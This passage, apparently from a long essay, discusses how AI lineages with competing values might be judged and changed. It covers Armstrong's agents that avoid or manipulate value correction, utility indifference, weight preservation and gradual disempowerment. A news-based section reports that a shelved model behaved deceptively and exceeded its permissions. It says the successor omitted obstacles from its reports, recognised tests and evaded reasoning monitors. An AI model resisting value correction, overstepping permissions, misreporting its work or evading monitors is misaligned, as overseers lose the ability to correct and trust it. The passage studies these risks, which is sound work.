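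The parties could also build what Bostrom and Carl Shulman call treaty bots, machines designed to enforce an agreement on their makers. Each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the design, and tampering can be hard to detect. In a 2015 programming contest, contestants wrote warhead-inspection software that looked harmless to expert readers but contained a hidden flaw. The winning program could mistake an object with very little nuclear material for a real warhead, which would let a country claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Some writers expect advanced AIs to avoid such problems by showing one another their code, but Assadi points out that systems like today's neural networks may be almost as opaque to themselves as our brains are to us.

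### Making a lineage willing to change its values

A losing lineage could adopt the winner's values and keep its resources, so nobody would have to seize them. However, most goals give an agent a reason to resist having them changed, because its future self would stop pursuing them.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, explains why an AI told to learn its values from others might avoid doing so. He imagines an agent that thinks it is equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it never asks which is right, it will cause the deaths, which it values at ½ × 3 = 1.5. If it expects to be told that baking cakes is right, asking will lead to one cake, which it values at 1. It therefore prefers not to ask. A lineage unsure of its own values could avoid a judge for the same reason, or try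 to influence the judge's answer.

To prevent this, Armstrong requires that no action the agent takes can change its expected credence in any moral view, given any fact. The agent can still learn from an answer, but it can't expect to gain by choosing whom to ask or when. He admits that nobody knows how to design such an agent.

He does describe a simpler agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. Let u measure success by its present values and v by the new ones. When a signal tells it to switch, its total utility becomes

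v − (the v it expects if it switches) + (the u it would have expected if the switch had failed).

Suppose an AI expects 10 units by its present values if it keeps them, and 4 units by the new values if it switches. Its expected total after switching is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, the same as if it kept its present values, so it has no reason to block the change or to seek it. After the switch, the −4 and +10 are fixed, so the AI can do better only by pursuing the new values. Before the switch, it acts as if its present values would last forever, so it doesn't rush to spend its resources before the judge decides.

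Indifference has serious gaps, some of which Armstrong takes from work with Nate Soares and others. The agent may destroy something its new values would need if doing so slightly benefits its present values. It has no reason to maintain the machinery that receives the signal. It may also build agents that lack this machinery, which matters because a lineage consists largely of successors that each version helps to produce. A commitment the first version accepts could disappear within a generation unless people checked every successor.

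The agent accepts only the kind of change its designers prescribed, which helps protect it against manipulation. But if every lineage accepted the same signal, whoever controlled that signal could rewrite them all without resistance. The world's diversity would again depend on a single point of control.

### Persuasion and imitation

If a good lineage spreads by persuasion, people choose to put their own resources behind it. A developer might read another company's constitution, decide it is better than its own, and train its next model on it. The better values would spread without anyone transferring chips, and the developer could reverse the decision later. Persuasion gives a central body less power than any other way of amplifying a lineage.

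Persuasion is also the least dependable. An AI that wants to preserve its goals will not adopt better ones just because it hears a good argument, so the people who control the lineages may have to be persuaded instead. If those people lose control, persuading them will no longer change the lineages. Persuasion must also keep pace with competition. In the earlier example of two equal lineages growing at 10% and 20% a period, the slower one would have to win over about 4% of its rival's resources every period to keep its half.

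People sometimes copy a way of life without agreeing with its values. Some hunter-gatherers became farmers because their alternatives were to leave or die. Similarly, developers who copied whichever constitution sold best would give it more influence, whether or not they thought its values were right.

### Stored weights

A lineage in storage does not have to compete. It needs no customers or income, its values do not drift, and storing a model's weights costs very little compared with running the model. Changes to an AI system can also be undone. Assadi suggests that if the goals of advanced systems drift, people might reset the systems to an earlier state, which is possible only if someone has kept that state.

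In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. Its reasons included research, users' attachment to particular models, the models' possible welfare, and the risk that a model will misbehave to avoid being replaced. None of these reasons requires Anthropic to run an old model again if its values turn out to be better. Openly published weights depend less on such promises, because anyone with a copy can keep it.

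An archive controls no resources, so a stored lineage depends completely on a later judge for influence. If there is a 30% chance that the judge will recognize the stored values as the best and give them control of all resources, the archive's expected value is 30% of the value of the best possible future.

A judge who chose a model stored for thirty years would have to restart it and give it resources, or train a modern system on its values, because the old model would probably be far less capable than its competitors. Training a modern system might require the original constitution, the training data and records of how the model behaved, as well as the weights. A developer can reduce the risk by running a lineage and also keeping its early versions. The lineage can then act for itself, and the developer can restore an early version if the lineage changes for the worse.

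### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of a verdict on its alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend. On 28 September 2026, the company said that it had dropped the release planned for October because of internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it also used external tools when this was unsafe. The model had become less likely to slack off on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions.

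Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that OpenAI would keep the base model and produce later versions of GPT-6 through further reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour.

OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it after cutting off their internet access. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, showed more signs of recognizing tests, and was better in some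 tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

The September verdict led OpenAI to accept a delay in a very competitive market. OpenAI could enforce the verdict easily because it was judging its own model. GPT-6.1 had no customers to protest and no resources of its own. To enforce a similar verdict against a rival lineage, OpenAI would have had to persuade or force another company to withdraw its model.

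The standard was also much narrower than a judge of value systems would need. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the rate of exceeding permissions as 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Staying within permissions matters whatever values turn out to be right, but a model with a perfect score could have almost any view of what to do with distant galaxies.

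The decision also did not move influence to a lineage that OpenAI thought was better. Anthropic launched a new model on the same day, and any customers it gained came without anyone comparing the two companies' values. OpenAI responded by continuing to train. It says its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra ranged from choosing training data to grading behaviour, so the company that judges its models also shapes them. Repairing a model can improve its lineage, but if all developers repair their models towards the same standard, the lineages will become more alike and a later judge will have less to choose from.

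### Acting before leverage disappears

OpenAI could carry out its verdict because people still controlled the next version. GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. As AI systems do more to build their successors, developers may find it harder to understand or redirect what they have built.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broader argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments, markets and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill those roles, institutions may gradually stop responding to human wishes without any AI seizing power. People could normally use political influence to make up for lost economic influence, but they might lose both together. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), compare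 this to countries whose governments rely on oil revenue and so have less reason to invest in their citizens.

Human judges might therefore become wiser while they lose the power to act. Suppose their accuracy, r, starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.02 a year until it reaches 0.8, and they can move 80% of resources at first. The table shows their gain with ten lineages if the share they can move halves every ten years and if it halves every thirty.

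| Years waited | r | Gain if power halves every 10 years | Gain if power halves every 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.25s | 0.25s |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.26s | 0.33s |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.25s | 0.39s |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.18s | 0.47s |
| 30 | 0.8 | 0.12s | 0.49s |

If power declines slowly, it is best to wait the full thirty years. If it declines quickly, the best time to act is after about four years, when the judges still judge rather poorly. These rates are invented, but they show that a long reflection is useful only if someone preserves the ability to act on its result.

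Some opportunities to gain influence may close early. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains that nothing travels faster than light, so nobody can overtake a fast enough wave of space settlers, and the first group to reach a region may hold an advantage there for a very long time. Early decisions about institutions can also last. Assadi's paper mentions political constitutions and features of world religions that have survived even though they don't seem to be the most competitive.

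That persistence could help, because people could set up binding agreements while they still have leverage and leave the verdict until later. In the example, if they could fix their power at 80% today and then wait thirty years to choose, they would gain 0.99s, about four times as much as by choosing now. But they would have to bind the lineages to a later verdict without fixing the standards the judge will use. If they locked in today's standards, r would still be 0.2 in thirty years, and they would gain only the 0.25s they could have had by choosing at the start.
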